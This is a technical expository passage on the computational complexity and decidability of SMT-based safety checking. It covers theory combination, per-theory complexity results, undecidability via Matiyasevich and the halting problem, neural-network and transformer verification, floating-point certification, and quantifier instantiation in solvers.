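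Even where theories can be combined, solving the combination can be slow. A theory is convex if, whenever constraints imply that at least one of several equalities holds, they also imply a specific one of them. Linear arithmetic is convex over the rational numbers but not over the integers, where 1 ≤ a ≤ 2, b = 1 and c = 2 imply that a equals b or c, but not which. For two convex theories, Bjørner's bound multiplies the running time of the separate solvers by n³, where n is the size of the query. In general the factor is 2^(n²), because the solver may have to guess which variables are equal.

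Equality with uninterpreted functions can be decided in O(n log n) time, and constraints on the difference of two integers, such as x − y ≤ 5, in polynomial time. Combining them gives an NP-complete problem, even for conjunctions. A reduction from 3-SAT shows the hardness. Let a, b and c be integers between 0 and 1, and let f be an uninterpreted function. The constraint f(a, b, c) ≠ f(0, 1, 0) rules out only a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, so it has the same effect as the clause (a or not b or c), or the rule "deny if not a and b and not c". Adding one such constraint per clause encodes any 3-SAT formula as a conjunction.

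Z3 usually guesses equalities from a candidate model. In the query x = f(y − 1) ∧ f(x) ≠ f(y), with x and y each 0 or 1, the arithmetic solver might first propose x = 0 and y = 0. Z3 then tries x = y, and the equality solver finds a contradiction with f(x) ≠ f(y). Z3 backtracks and tries x = 0 and y = 1, which satisfies the query if f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1.

### What each theory costs

Linear arithmetic allows sums, comparisons and multiplication by constants. A conjunction over the real numbers is a linear program, which Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 can be solved in polynomial time. Over the integers, even a conjunction is NP-complete. It is NP-hard because inequalities can encode Boolean clauses. For example, (a or not b or c) becomes a + (1 − b) + c ≥ 1, with each variable between 0 and 1. Richard Karp included a version of this problem in his 1972 list of NP-complete problems. Christos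 Papadimitriou proved in 1981 that a satisfiable system always has a solution with polynomially many digits, which puts the problem in NP. A solver typically starts by looking for a solution over the real numbers. If it finds x = 1/2 for an integer variable x, it adds "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1", so it may have to split into cases even when the query is a conjunction.

Arrays also introduce implicit alternatives. Reading position j after a write at position i returns the new value if i = j and the old one otherwise. A query that writes to ten unknown positions and then reads one has up to eleven possible sources for the result. Peter Downey and Ravi Sethi showed in 1978 that deciding whether a conjunction of array constraints is satisfiable is NP-complete.

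For bit-vectors, the difficulty depends on how the input writes the widths. Z3 bit-blasts a bit-vector query, translating it into a SAT formula with one variable per bit. To add two numbers, it computes each bit of the sum from the two input bits and a carry. If widths are written in unary, so that a 64-bit variable takes 64 symbols of input, the translation is polynomial and the problem is NP-complete (Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere 2012, *Complexity of Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width*). But the standard input language uses ordinary numerals, so the width of a million-bit variable takes only seven digits. The problem is then NEXPTIME-complete, according to *Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics*. NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which checking a certificate may take exponential time, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. If the logic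 allows only bitwise operations and equality, without shifts, the problem is NP-complete again.

Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere, in *Efficiently Solving Bit-Vector Problems Using Model Checkers*, give a 225-byte query with three million-bit variables. It requires z = x + y, z = x shifted left by one place, and x ≠ y. Simple algebra shows that the query is unsatisfiable, since a left shift doubles x, so x + y = 2x and therefore y = x. Translated into a list of clauses, the query takes up 843 megabytes. The increase in size is modest for ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit programs, but Bjørner and colleagues report that the 256-bit words in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) are difficult for Z3's translation to handle.

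Nonlinear arithmetic adds multiplication of variables. Alfred Tarski showed that it is still decidable over the real numbers, and Z3 has a dedicated engine for it. John Canny proved in 1988 that checking the satisfiability of formulas without quantifiers is in PSPACE, meaning it needs only polynomial memory. The problem is NP-hard even for conjunctions, since a² = a forces a to be 0 or 1.

String theories describe text by joining pieces together. In the cloud policy, the condition that a prefix begin with "cs240/Exam" means that the prefix equals "cs240/Exam" followed by some unknown string. Harder equations have an unknown on both sides, as in x + "ab" = "ba" + x, which x = "b" solves. Gennady Makanin proved in 1977 that such equations are decidable, and Wojciech Plandowski showed in 1999 that they are in PSPACE. Real programs also do arithmetic on string lengths and convert between strings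 and numbers. Vijay Ganesh and Murphy Berzish proved in 2016 that adding both operations makes the theory undecidable.

The bottom row of the table, nonlinear arithmetic over the integers, rests on a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970.

| Theory | Plain conjunction | Arbitrary formula | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality with uninterpreted functions | O(n log n) | NP-complete | Bjørner |
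| Linear real arithmetic | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Khachiyan |
| Linear integer arithmetic | NP-complete | NP-complete | Karp; Papadimitriou |
| Arrays | NP-complete | NP-complete | Downey and Sethi |
| Bit-vectors, widths in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete | Kovásznai and colleagues |
| Bit-vectors, widths in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | NEXPTIME-complete | *Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics* |
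| Nonlinear real arithmetic | NP-hard, in PSPACE | NP-hard, in PSPACE | Canny |
| Strings (equations only) | NP-hard, in PSPACE | NP-hard, in PSPACE | Plandowski |
| Nonlinear integer arithmetic | Undecidable | Undecidable | Matiyasevich |

### Multiplication over the integers

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved that no such method exists. He showed that for every semi-decidable set of whole numbers there is a polynomial p such that n is in the set exactly when p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has a solution in whole numbers. For example, n is composite exactly when n = (x + 2)(y + 2) for some whole numbers x, y ≥ 0.

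If we number all programs, the set of programs that eventually stop is also semi-decidable. By the theorem, there is a polynomial h such that h(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has an integer solution exactly when program n stops. An algorithm that decided whether integer equations have solutions would therefore decide which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. A single equation counts as a conjunction, so the problem is undecidable even for formulas without "or".

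A solver can still confirm that a violation query has a solution, because trying all combinations of integers in order of size will eventually find one. This may take a long time. No solution of x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 was known until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one with 17-digit numbers. If the query has no solution, the search runs forever, though a separate argument can sometimes prove that none exists. For example, x³ + y³ + z³ = 4 has no solution because a cube leaves remainder 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and no sum of three such remainders leaves remainder 4. But no fixed set of proof rules can cover every case. If one did, a program could search for a solution and a proof in parallel, and one search would always succeed, making the problem decidable.

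A checker for rules with integer multiplication can find any violation given unlimited time, but it will never prove some safe rules safe.

An engineer can often avoid nonlinear integer arithmetic, which is undecidable. An 8 percent tax on an unknown price is linear, and unit price times quantity is linear if either one is a known number. Another option is to let the variables be real numbers, which makes the theory decidable. The reals over-approximate the integers, so an unsat result carries over. A sat result may be spurious, as with x² = 2, which has a real solution but no integer one.

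### The same guard over two kinds of number

Suppose the shop caps each customer's refunds at 250 dollars a month, so the guard allows a refund when spent + amount ≤ 250. A customer who has already received 200 dollars asks for 100 more. Over the integers, the sum is 300, and the guard blocks the refund. But if the code stores the sum in an 8-bit variable, which holds 0 to 255, the result changes. Bit-vector arithmetic is arithmetic modulo 2^w for width w (*Solving bitvectors with MCSAT*, 2020), so the sum wraps around to 300 − 256 = 44. Since 44 ≤ 250, the guard allows the refund.

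The violation query combines two conditions, that the guard admits the refund and that the true total exceeds 250. With integers, it contains both spent + amount ≤ 250 and spent + amount > 250, so the solver returns unsat. With 8-bit variables and a wider variable for the true total, the solver returns sat, with values such as spent = 200 and amount = 100. When spent is 200, the guard correctly admits amounts from 0 to 50, blocks only 51 to 55, and wrongly admits all 200 amounts from 56 to 255.

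Rewriting the guard as amount ≤ 250 − spent removes the error as long as spent never exceeds 250. If spent were 252, the subtraction would wrap around to 254. The solver can check that spent stays at or below 250 along with the rewritten guard. Neither theory can safely replace the other. Integers miss the wraparound, and they can also produce spurious violations because they allow values that no 8-bit variable can hold. The right choice depends on the code, since integers have no fixed width in Python but do in C.

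### Neural networks

Neural network verification uses most of these theories. The most common building block of a network is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The rest of a simple network consists of sums with fixed weights. A verification query describes the allowed inputs, such as every image close to a given one, and the forbidden outputs, such as a wrong label. Each ReLU with input u and output v adds the constraint "u ≥ 0 and v = u, or u ≤ 0 and v = 0". The query is therefore a formula of linear real arithmetic with one disjunction per ReLU.

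A network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x) is safe if y never exceeds 1. Checking this involves four cases, one for each combination of the two ReLUs being on or off. If only the first is on, y = 2x − 1, and a violation would need x > 1. If only the second is on, y = 1 − 2x, and a violation would need x < 0. If both are on or both are off, x = 1/2 and y = 0. No case allows a violation, so the network is safe. With 300 ReLUs there could be 2^300 cases, about 2 × 10^90, though solvers skip many of them. For example, if x lies between 0.6 and 1, the first ReLU is always on and needs no split.

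Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced the solver Reluplex, that verifying properties of neural networks with ReLUs is NP-complete. ReLUs can encode Boolean clauses. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(b − a − c) is 0 when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and 1 otherwise, so it computes (a or not b or c). ReLUs can also force an input x between 0 and 1 to be exactly 0 or 1, because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only at those two values.

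To prove membership in NP, Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as the certificate, which works only if some violating input has reasonably few digits. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange, in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), instead used a list of which ReLUs are on. Given that list, the query becomes a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) describes and repairs flaws in the earlier proofs but finds no reason to doubt the result. It also extends membership in NP to all piecewise linear activation functions.

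Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem remains NP-complete even when no layer has more than four neurons. They also studied networks applied repeatedly to their own output, as happens when a neural controller steers a machine step by step. Deciding whether such a system can reach a forbidden state is NP-complete if the input gives the maximum number of steps in unary, NEXPTIME-complete if it gives the number in binary, and undecidable if there is no maximum.

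For any computer program, the proof constructs a network that simulates the program when the system applies the network repeatedly. Each layer has at most four neurons, and the number of layers depends on the size of the program. The network stores the program's memory, an endless string of bits, as a single number in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. Strings that start with 0 then become numbers between 1/3 and 1/2, and strings that start with 1 become numbers between 5/6 and 1. The gap between these ranges lets a ReLU network, which can only compute continuous functions, read the first bit exactly. Most numbers don't encode a string this way, so one coordinate of the network is a flag that becomes positive and stays positive if the simulation reads an invalid digit. This flag allows the result to hold for the simple boxes of starting points that practical verifiers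 use.

With smooth activation functions such as tanh, the problem can no longer be expressed in linear arithmetic. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) connects it to Tarski's question of whether the real numbers with the exponential function have a decidable theory, and Bournez and colleagues write that its decidability depends on contested hypotheses. They avoid the difficulty by allowing a tolerance δ. An algorithm must answer yes if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region and no if none comes within 2δ, and it may answer either way in between. A "no" still proves safety, but a "yes" may be a false alarm if the outputs come close to the forbidden region without entering it. This version is NP-complete at width 6 for tanh, the sigmoid and other common functions.

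Transformers read text of any length, so verifying one means searching infinitely many inputs. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) showed in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that, in general, no algorithm can decide whether some text makes a given transformer produce a given output. Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable, and it is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary. Restricting the transformer to fixed-width numbers also makes the problem decidable, but it is still NEXPTIME-hard.

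*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) uses Matiyasevich's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide whether a transformer accepts at least one text, even if the transformer has only two attention layers and no information about word order. Such a transformer can test whether a polynomial in the number of times each word occurs is zero. Each unknown in the equation is the count of one word, so a text that the transformer accepts gives a solution. The proof requires numbers of unlimited precision. Two related results make the same kind of assumption. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) shows that a version of this problem is undecidable for state space models, an alternative to transformers. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows that transformers that write out intermediate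 steps can carry out any computation.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) covers transformers with fixed precision, which real hardware uses, and a simplified kind of attention in which each position copies from a single other position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete and can therefore require exponential memory. Small transformers of this kind can check that a text counts through 2^(2^n) steps, so the shortest text they accept may be at least that long. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308 symbols, and testing short texts would never reveal that the transformer accepts anything. These are worst cases, and Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't count so far. They consider transformers largely out of reach of verification tools in practice, while tools for feed-forward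 networks can prove robustness for some with more than a million neurons.

### When the network runs on rounded numbers

Most proofs about neural networks treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. The SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases over the real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version can decrease. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.9374999 at x ≈ 15.0000029. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing holds for the mathematical network but not for the program.

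Verifying the program itself has proved difficult. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, ranging from single functions to whole networks, with the correct verdicts known in advance. On average, the tools gave the right verdict in 11 percent of cases and a wrong one in 3 percent, so more than a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. Changing the theory can also increase the problem's computational complexity. Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks over the real numbers, but PSPACE-hard for networks with low-precision weights and specifications about individual bits.

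How often rounding changes a verdict depends on how narrowly the property holds. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a sound but incomplete method. The method calculates a number L that limits how fast the gap between the top score and any other can shrink as the input moves, and certifies an input if the gap is larger than L times the permitted distance ε. With a gap of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 1.5, so the label can't change. Murray used a certifier that calculates exactly and searched for pairs of inputs, within the certified distance, that the 32-bit network labels differently. The search found such pairs for three image classifiers, but only at distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. It found none among the test images at the distances people normally use, 0.141 to 0.3.

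Rounding errors in those networks are tiny, but the certifier never checks that they are. Murray's own method therefore bounds how far rounding can move the outputs for any input within the permitted distance, and requires the gap to exceed that bound as well. It rejects every certificate that the search refuted. It also rejects few valid certificates on most of the networks, though image recognition on the CIFAR-10 data set is the main exception. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is a separate, unproved Python implementation.

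## Why first-order entailment is only semi-decidable

Many safety rules cover all refunds, users or log entries, however many there are, so they need quantifiers. "Every refund has an earlier authentication" contains two: for all refunds x, there exists an authentication y that came before x. Over an unlimited domain, rules like this make entailment semi-decidable, meaning that a program can always find a proof if the rules entail the safety property but may run forever if they don't.

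### Every entailed claim has a proof

A proof is a finite list of formulas. Each one is a rule of the system, a basic law of logic, or the result of applying a fixed inference step to earlier formulas, such as deriving B from A and "if A then B". A program can check a proof by comparing each line with the lines before it. Entailment is a statement about every interpretation, including those with infinite domains. Even so, by the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1930, any claim that a set of rules entails has a proof from those rules.

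A program can therefore confirm every entailment by generating all strings of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each is a proof of the claim. If a proof exists, the program eventually reaches it. The method is impractical because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^34 strings of length 20 alone.

### Herbrand's procedure by hand

Jacques Herbrand's doctoral thesis, also from 1930, contains the basis of a better method, which turns a quantified query into a series of true/false ones. Suppose the shop's event log obeys the authentication rule and contains a refund r. Does it follow that someone authenticated? The violation query has three lines:

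- for all x, if Refund(x), then there exists y such that Auth(y) and Before(y, x)
- Refund(r)
- for all y, not Auth(y)

The procedure first removes "there exists" by Skolemisation, which introduces a new function a, where a(x) stands for an authentication that came before refund x. The first line becomes two rules, "if Refund(x) then Auth(a(x))" and "if Refund(x) then Before(a(x), x)". Ge and de Moura (2009) explain in *Complete Instantiation for Quantified Formulas in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* that the new query is satisfiable exactly when the old one is. Only "for all" remains, and the procedure replaces each variable with terms built from the query's own symbols: r, a(r), a(a(r)) and so on.

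Using only r gives four instances:

- if Refund(r) then Auth(a(r))
- if Refund(r) then Before(a(r), r)
- Refund(r)
- not Auth(r)

These formulas contain no variables, so a SAT solver can check them. It finds a solution in which Auth(r) is false and the other atoms are true. The procedure then adds the instances for a(r), including "not Auth(a(r))". But Refund(r) and the first instance imply Auth(a(r)), so the list is now contradictory and the procedure stops. This proves that any log that obeys the rule and contains a refund also contains an authentication.

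The procedure finds a contradiction whenever there is one, provided it eventually considers every instance. Every instance follows from the rules, so a contradiction among the instances is a contradiction among the rules. Conversely, if every finite set of instances is satisfiable, then by the compactness theorem a single assignment satisfies all the instances at once, and the terms r, a(r), a(a(r)), … form the domain of a model of the rules.

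Replacing the last line of the query with "not Approved(r)" asks whether the rules guarantee a manager's approval. They don't, but the procedure never stops, because it keeps producing longer terms and every list it produces is satisfiable. A person quickly sees a counterexample with two events, an authentication and a later refund without approval. A program can find it too if it also tries every interpretation with one object, then with two, and so on. This combined search halts on every query that is contradictory or has a finite model. Some queries have only infinite models, and no search can halt with the right answer on all of them.

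### A machine described by rules

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method that decides whether a formula of first-order logic is valid. *On consistency and existence in mathematics* (2020) notes that Hilbert clearly expected such a method to exist. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that none exists. The result also covers entailment from a finite set of rules, because rules R entail a statement S exactly when "if R then S" is valid.

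Like the result about integer equations, the proof relies on the fact that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program stops. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) give the usual argument for this in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*. Suppose a program H could solve it. Write a program q that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p would stop when given its own text. If p would stop, q enters an endless loop, and if p wouldn't, q stops. Given its own text, q therefore stops exactly when it doesn't stop, so H can't exist. Turing proved that no machine can decide whether a given machine ever prints a certain symbol, an equivalent problem, and derived the result about logic from that. His paper contains neither the halting problem nor the argument above.

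To transfer the result to logic, we need rules that entail "the machine halts" exactly when it does. A two-counter machine keeps them short. It stores two whole numbers, and each line of its program either adds 1 to a counter or tests one. Marvin Minsky showed that such machines can carry out any computation. Here is a small one:

- Line 0: add 1 to the first counter.
- Line 1: add 1 to the first counter.
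- Line 2: if the first counter is above zero, subtract 1 and go to line 3; otherwise go to line 4.
- Line 3: if the second counter is above zero, subtract 1 and go to line 4; otherwise go to line 2.
- Line 4: halt.

In the rules, 0 is a constant, s(x) stands for the number after x, and L2(x, y), for example, means that the machine reaches line 2 with x and y in its counters. Each rule holds for all x and y:

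- L0(0, 0)
- if L0(x, y) then L1(s(x), y)
- if L1(x, y) then L2(s(x), y)
- if L2(s(x), y) then L3(x, y)
- if L2(0, y) then L4(0, y)
- if L3(x, s(y)) then L4(x, y)
- if L3(x, 0) then L2(x, 0)

The claim is that L4(x, y) holds for some x and y. Starting from L0(0, 0), the rules give L1(s(0), 0), L2(s(s(0)), 0), L3(s(0), 0), L2(s(0), 0), L3(0, 0), L2(0, 0) and finally L4(0, 0). This chain proves the claim in seven steps, one for each step of the machine. Any machine that halts gives such a chain, so its rules entail that it halts.

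Suppose instead that a machine never halts. For example, with two more "add 1" lines inserted after line 2, each pass through the loop would increase the first counter by 1, and the machine would run forever. We can interpret the rules over the whole numbers, with s(x) as x + 1 and each L predicate true of exactly the counter values with which the machine reaches that line. Every rule is true in this interpretation because each one describes a step of the machine, but the claim is false, so the rules don't entail it.

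A program can write out these rules for any machine. If an algorithm decided entailment, it would also decide which machines halt, so no such algorithm exists. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that first-order logic is undecidable. All the rules above are Horn clauses, which a program can check quickly when the variables are only true or false. With quantifiers and a function such as s, entailment is undecidable even for Horn clauses.

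### Seniority rules with no finite model

A query that defeats the combined search need not describe a machine. Let the domain be a company's approvers, and let Senior(x, y) mean that x is senior to y. The company has three rules:

- No one is senior to themselves: for all x, not Senior(x, x).
- Seniority carries over: for all x, y and z, if Senior(x, y) and Senior(y, z), then Senior(x, z).
- Every approver has a senior approver: for all x, there exists y such that Senior(y, x).

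These rules have no finite model. Suppose there are only n approvers. Starting with any approver, we can keep adding someone senior to the last one until the list has n + 1 entries, so some approver must appear twice. Because seniority is transitive, everyone on the list is senior to everyone before them. The repeated approver is therefore senior to themselves, which the first rule forbids.

These conditions have an infinite model, the whole numbers, with x senior to y when x > y. No number is greater than itself, the relation is transitive, and x + 1 is greater than x for every x.

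A prover finds no contradiction in the rules, because there is none. Herbrand's procedure keeps lengthening the chain of approvers without ever reaching a contradiction. A search through finite domains fails at every size. *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) reports that SMT solvers typically return unknown or time out in such cases, and describes a real verification attempt where this happened. It proposes limiting the number of instances and examining the finite models that result. Here those models would show three approvers in a row, then four, then five, which might lead an engineer to see the problem. Such cases may be uncommon. Reynolds (2017), in *Constraint Solving for Finite Model Finding in SMT Solvers*, writes that satisfiable formulas from verification usually have small finite models, at least when their quantifiers range over uninterpreted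 objects or finite sets of values.

Still, the example shows a weakness in the usual check for contradictory rules, which is to submit them without the violation. A real company has finitely many approvers, so it can never follow all three rules, and any safety property would hold trivially for a company that did. But the rules are satisfiable with infinitely many approvers, so no prover can report a contradiction. Asking whether rules can be satisfied in some finite domain is a different problem, which is also undecidable.

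### What a safety check can confirm

Safety is a form of entailment, so when rules in first-order logic are safe, a finite proof exists and a program can in principle find it. When the rules are not safe, the program may run forever without reporting this, because the violation may be an infinite interpretation. The reverse holds for quantifier-free integer arithmetic with multiplication, where a violation is a few integers, so a program can find a violation if one exists but may never confirm safety.

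When a prover times out, the engineer gets no counterexample and can't tell an unsafe rule set from a safe one with a long proof. If we could calculate from a query's length how long a prover must run before we can conclude that no proof exists, running it that long would decide entailment, which is impossible. So for any time limit that a program can calculate, some safe rule set takes longer to prove safe. Even small Turing machines can run for a very long time before halting. Among those with five states and two symbols that halt when started on a blank tape, the longest run takes 47,176,870 steps. For six states, the longest known run has too many steps to write out in ordinary digits.

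The encoding also affects which verdict a program can confirm. In the rules for the two-counter machine, the entailed claim is that the machine reaches a certain line. If reaching that line violates safety, a proof of the claim means "not safe", and the machine is safe only if some interpretation makes the rules true and the claim false. Lisitsa (2010) used this encoding in *Finite Model Finding for Parameterized Verification* to verify systems with infinitely many states.

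For example, suppose the shop's log starts empty, every refund adds two entries, and we want to check that the log never contains exactly seven. Let R(x) mean that the log can reach length x. The rules are R(0) and "if R(x) then R(s(s(x)))", and the violation is R(7), with 7 written as seven applications of s to 0. Take an interpretation with only two objects, "even" and "odd", where 0 is "even", s switches between the two objects, and R is true only of "even". Both rules are true and R(7) is false, so the log never has seven entries, although it can grow without limit.

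Lisitsa proved that searching for finite interpretations of this kind can solve every safety problem solvable by regular model checking, an established method for infinite-state systems. The search never ends if the only suitable interpretations are infinite. No encoding lets a program confirm both verdicts in every case, because running the two searches side by side would then solve the halting problem.

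### Quantifiers with integer arithmetic

Safety rules often combine quantifiers with numbers. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that whole-number arithmetic with addition and quantifiers, but no multiplication of variables, is decidable. In a 1972 report, Peter Downey showed that adding a single predicate that takes one number and has no fixed meaning makes this arithmetic undecidable. His proof encodes two-counter machines.

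*The Universal Fragment of Presburger Arithmetic with Unary Uninterpreted Predicates is Undecidable* (Horbach, Voigt and Weidenbach, 2017) gives a version of the encoding that needs only "for all". The truth values of P on the whole numbers form an infinite string of bits, which can serve as unlimited memory. The encoding divides this string into blocks, one per step of the machine, and each block stores the line number and both counters. For the five-line program above, the first block starts at position 10, and each later block starts at four times the position of the one before. The block for the halting step therefore starts at position 10 × 4^7 = 163,840. The rules can refer to the next block using addition alone, because 4x is x + x + x + x. The last rule is that the machine never halts, so the query is unsatisfiable exactly when the machine halts.

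Horbach and colleagues prove that a program can still detect every unsatisfiable query as long as the query uses only universal quantifiers and its uninterpreted symbols are all predicates. In this form, the problem is no harder than entailment in pure first-order logic.

A single "for all … there exists" removes this guarantee. The proof uses a machine that can choose between two lines at some steps, and a rule that for every position there is a later block in which the machine is at line 0. The query is satisfiable exactly when some infinite sequence of choices returns to line 0 infinitely often. Deciding whether such a sequence exists is much harder than the halting problem, and even a program that could look up the answer to any halting question couldn't always do it. No program can confirm every satisfiable query of this kind or every unsatisfiable one. *Presburger arithmetic with unary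 predicates is Π11 complete* (Halpern, 1991) proves that the full language has exactly this level of difficulty and that adding more predicates doesn't increase it.

Ge and de Moura give a small example of how Herbrand's procedure breaks down. Suppose job grades are whole numbers, and let f(x) be the grade of the person who signs off requests from grade x. The query has three lines:

- for all x, f(x) < f(f(x))
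- for all x, f(x) < a
- 1 < f(0)

The grades f(0), f(f(0)), f(f(f(0))) and so on increase by at least 1 each time but must all stay below the fixed number a, which is impossible. But any finite set of instances is satisfiable. If the procedure has reached the hundredth grade in the chain, the grades can run from 2 to 101 with a = 102. So compactness fails when the domain must be the ordinary integers. Adding every true statement about the addition and order of integers as an axiom doesn't help, because these statements are also true in "nonstandard" models, which contain elements larger than every ordinary integer, and a could be one of those.

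A person can prove the contradiction by induction, and an engineer could add an induction principle for f to the axioms. But no list of principles that a program can generate is enough for every query, so provers aim for weaker guarantees. *ALASCA* (Korovin, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that is complete for a list of axioms covering part of linear arithmetic. The method can prove every claim that is true in all models of those axioms, but it may miss claims that depend on facts the axioms leave out. Even so, the prover Vampire with this method added solved more problems overall than existing provers. Korovin et al. also note that the underlying limit applies even if the quantifiers range only over objects that aren't numbers. The rule "for every user, the amount spent is at most the user's limit" quantifies only over such objects.

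Some rules about numbers are still decidable. If log times are whole numbers, "every refund has an authentication in the 30 minutes before it" needs only comparisons, a fixed offset and one-place predicates. Richard Büchi's 1962 decidability theorem covers such rules. It doesn't cover a retry rule in which each wait is twice as long as the last, because that rule needs x + x. Functions can also bring addition back into a language that allows only "add 1" and "subtract 1". Horbach and colleagues define addition with rules such as add(x, y + 1) = add(x + 1, y) for y ≥ 0, and prove that no program can confirm every unsatisfiable query in that language either.

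| Form of the violation query | Can a program confirm every unsat ("safe")? | Can a program confirm every sat ("not safe")? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear integer arithmetic, no quantifiers | Yes | Yes |
| Integer multiplication, no quantifiers | No | Yes |
| First-order logic without a theory | Yes | No |
| Linear integer arithmetic with uninterpreted predicates, "for all" only | Yes | No |
| Linear integer arithmetic with uninterpreted predicates, "for all … there exists" | No | No |

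### What undecidability does not mean

First-order entailment is undecidable even though, by Gödel's completeness theorem, the inference steps of first-order logic are enough to prove everything that a set of rules entails. Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 is about sets of axioms. If a consistent set includes enough arithmetic and a program can list its members, some statement can be neither proved nor refuted from it.

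A theory is decidable if an algorithm can determine which statements follow from it, even if the theory neither proves nor refutes some statements. The theory with = as its only symbol and no axioms doesn't settle whether the domain has more than one object, but Leopold Löwenheim showed in 1915 how to decide which statements in this language are valid. The set of all true statements about whole numbers with + and × settles every statement in its language but is undecidable. *Foundations* (2020) explains that if a theory settles every statement and a program can generate its axioms, the theory is decidable, because a search for a proof of A or of "not A" always ends.

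Undecidability is a property of a class of queries. For any single query, either a program that always prints "sat" or one that always prints "unsat" is correct, but by the theorem no single program is correct for all queries. The combined search fails on the seniority rules, but an engineer who suspects that the whole numbers are a model can replace Senior(x, y) with x > y. The rules then become statements of Presburger arithmetic, which a solver can decide. Every sound checker fails to answer some query, and if an engineer extends it to handle that query, the extended checker will fail on another. How much this matters depends on the rules a project needs to check.

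More computing power doesn't remove the limit. A fast enough computer could solve any 3-SAT formula by trying every assignment, but the halting argument doesn't depend on speed or memory. Hamkins and Nenu note that it works for essentially any notion of computation. Quantum computers have the same limit because an ordinary computer can simulate them, though perhaps very slowly. The theorem also applies to AI models that write proofs, since they are programs. Better provers and faster machines find longer proofs and so confirm that more rule sets are safe, but they can't always determine whether a proof exists when a search has found nothing so far.

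## What solvers do with quantifiers, and what "unknown" means

Herbrand's procedure tries terms in a fixed order, which is far too slow for the queries engineers submit. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a short function that computes an upper bound for a list of numbers. One of the queries needed to verify it is about 6,000 lines long, because the verification tool adds general axioms about lists and other standard structures. The core of the proof needs only one instance of one rule.

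A solver therefore has to choose which instances to use. The SAT solver inside it treats each "for all" statement as a single true/false variable. When it sets that variable to true, a separate part of the solver picks values for the quantified variables and adds the resulting instances as ordinary clauses, and the search continues. The two main ways to pick the values are pattern matching and model-based instantiation.

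### Pattern matching

Pattern matching, or E-matching, attaches a pattern (also called a trigger) to each "for all" statement. The pattern is a term that contains the statement's variables. The solver makes an instance of the statement only when a term of that shape occurs in the query or in an earlier instance. The E stands for equality, because the solver matches terms up to the equalities it has already derived.

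*Machine Learning for Quantifier Selection in cvc5* (2024) gives a small example in which trigger matching succeeds. The query contains p(a), a = f(24) and the rule "for all x, not p(f(x)) or x < 0", with the trigger p(f(x)). No term literally has the form p(f(…)), but a equals f(24), so p(a) matches the trigger with x = 24. This gives the instance "not p(f(24)) or 24 < 0". Both halves are false, so the solver returns unsat after using just one of the rule's infinitely many instances.

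A solver can miss a contradiction because no trigger fires. For example, one of the shop's policy files might contain the rule "for every customer x, limit(x) ≤ 100" and another the rule "for every customer x, limit(x) ≥ 200", both with the trigger limit(x). The rules contradict each other, since a domain always has at least one object. But if the query mentions no particular customer, the trigger has no term to match, and the solver returns unknown. If someone adds a line about the limit of a customer c, both rules fire and the solver returns unsat.

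This can hide contradictions in the rules. The usual test for this is to submit the rules without the violation, but here the solver returns unknown. If a later query happens to mention a customer's limit, the solver returns unsat whatever the violation is, so every property checked this way looks safe. *Identifying Overly Restrictive Matching Patterns in SMT-based Program Verifiers (extended version)* (2021) presents a method for generating the missing terms. In its example, adding one artificial term about the length of a sequence lets the solver prove that a set of axioms is contradictory.

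The opposite problem is a trigger that never stops firing. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, use this query, with the trigger f(x):

- for all x, f(x + 1) > f(x)
- f(0) > 0
- f(3) < 0

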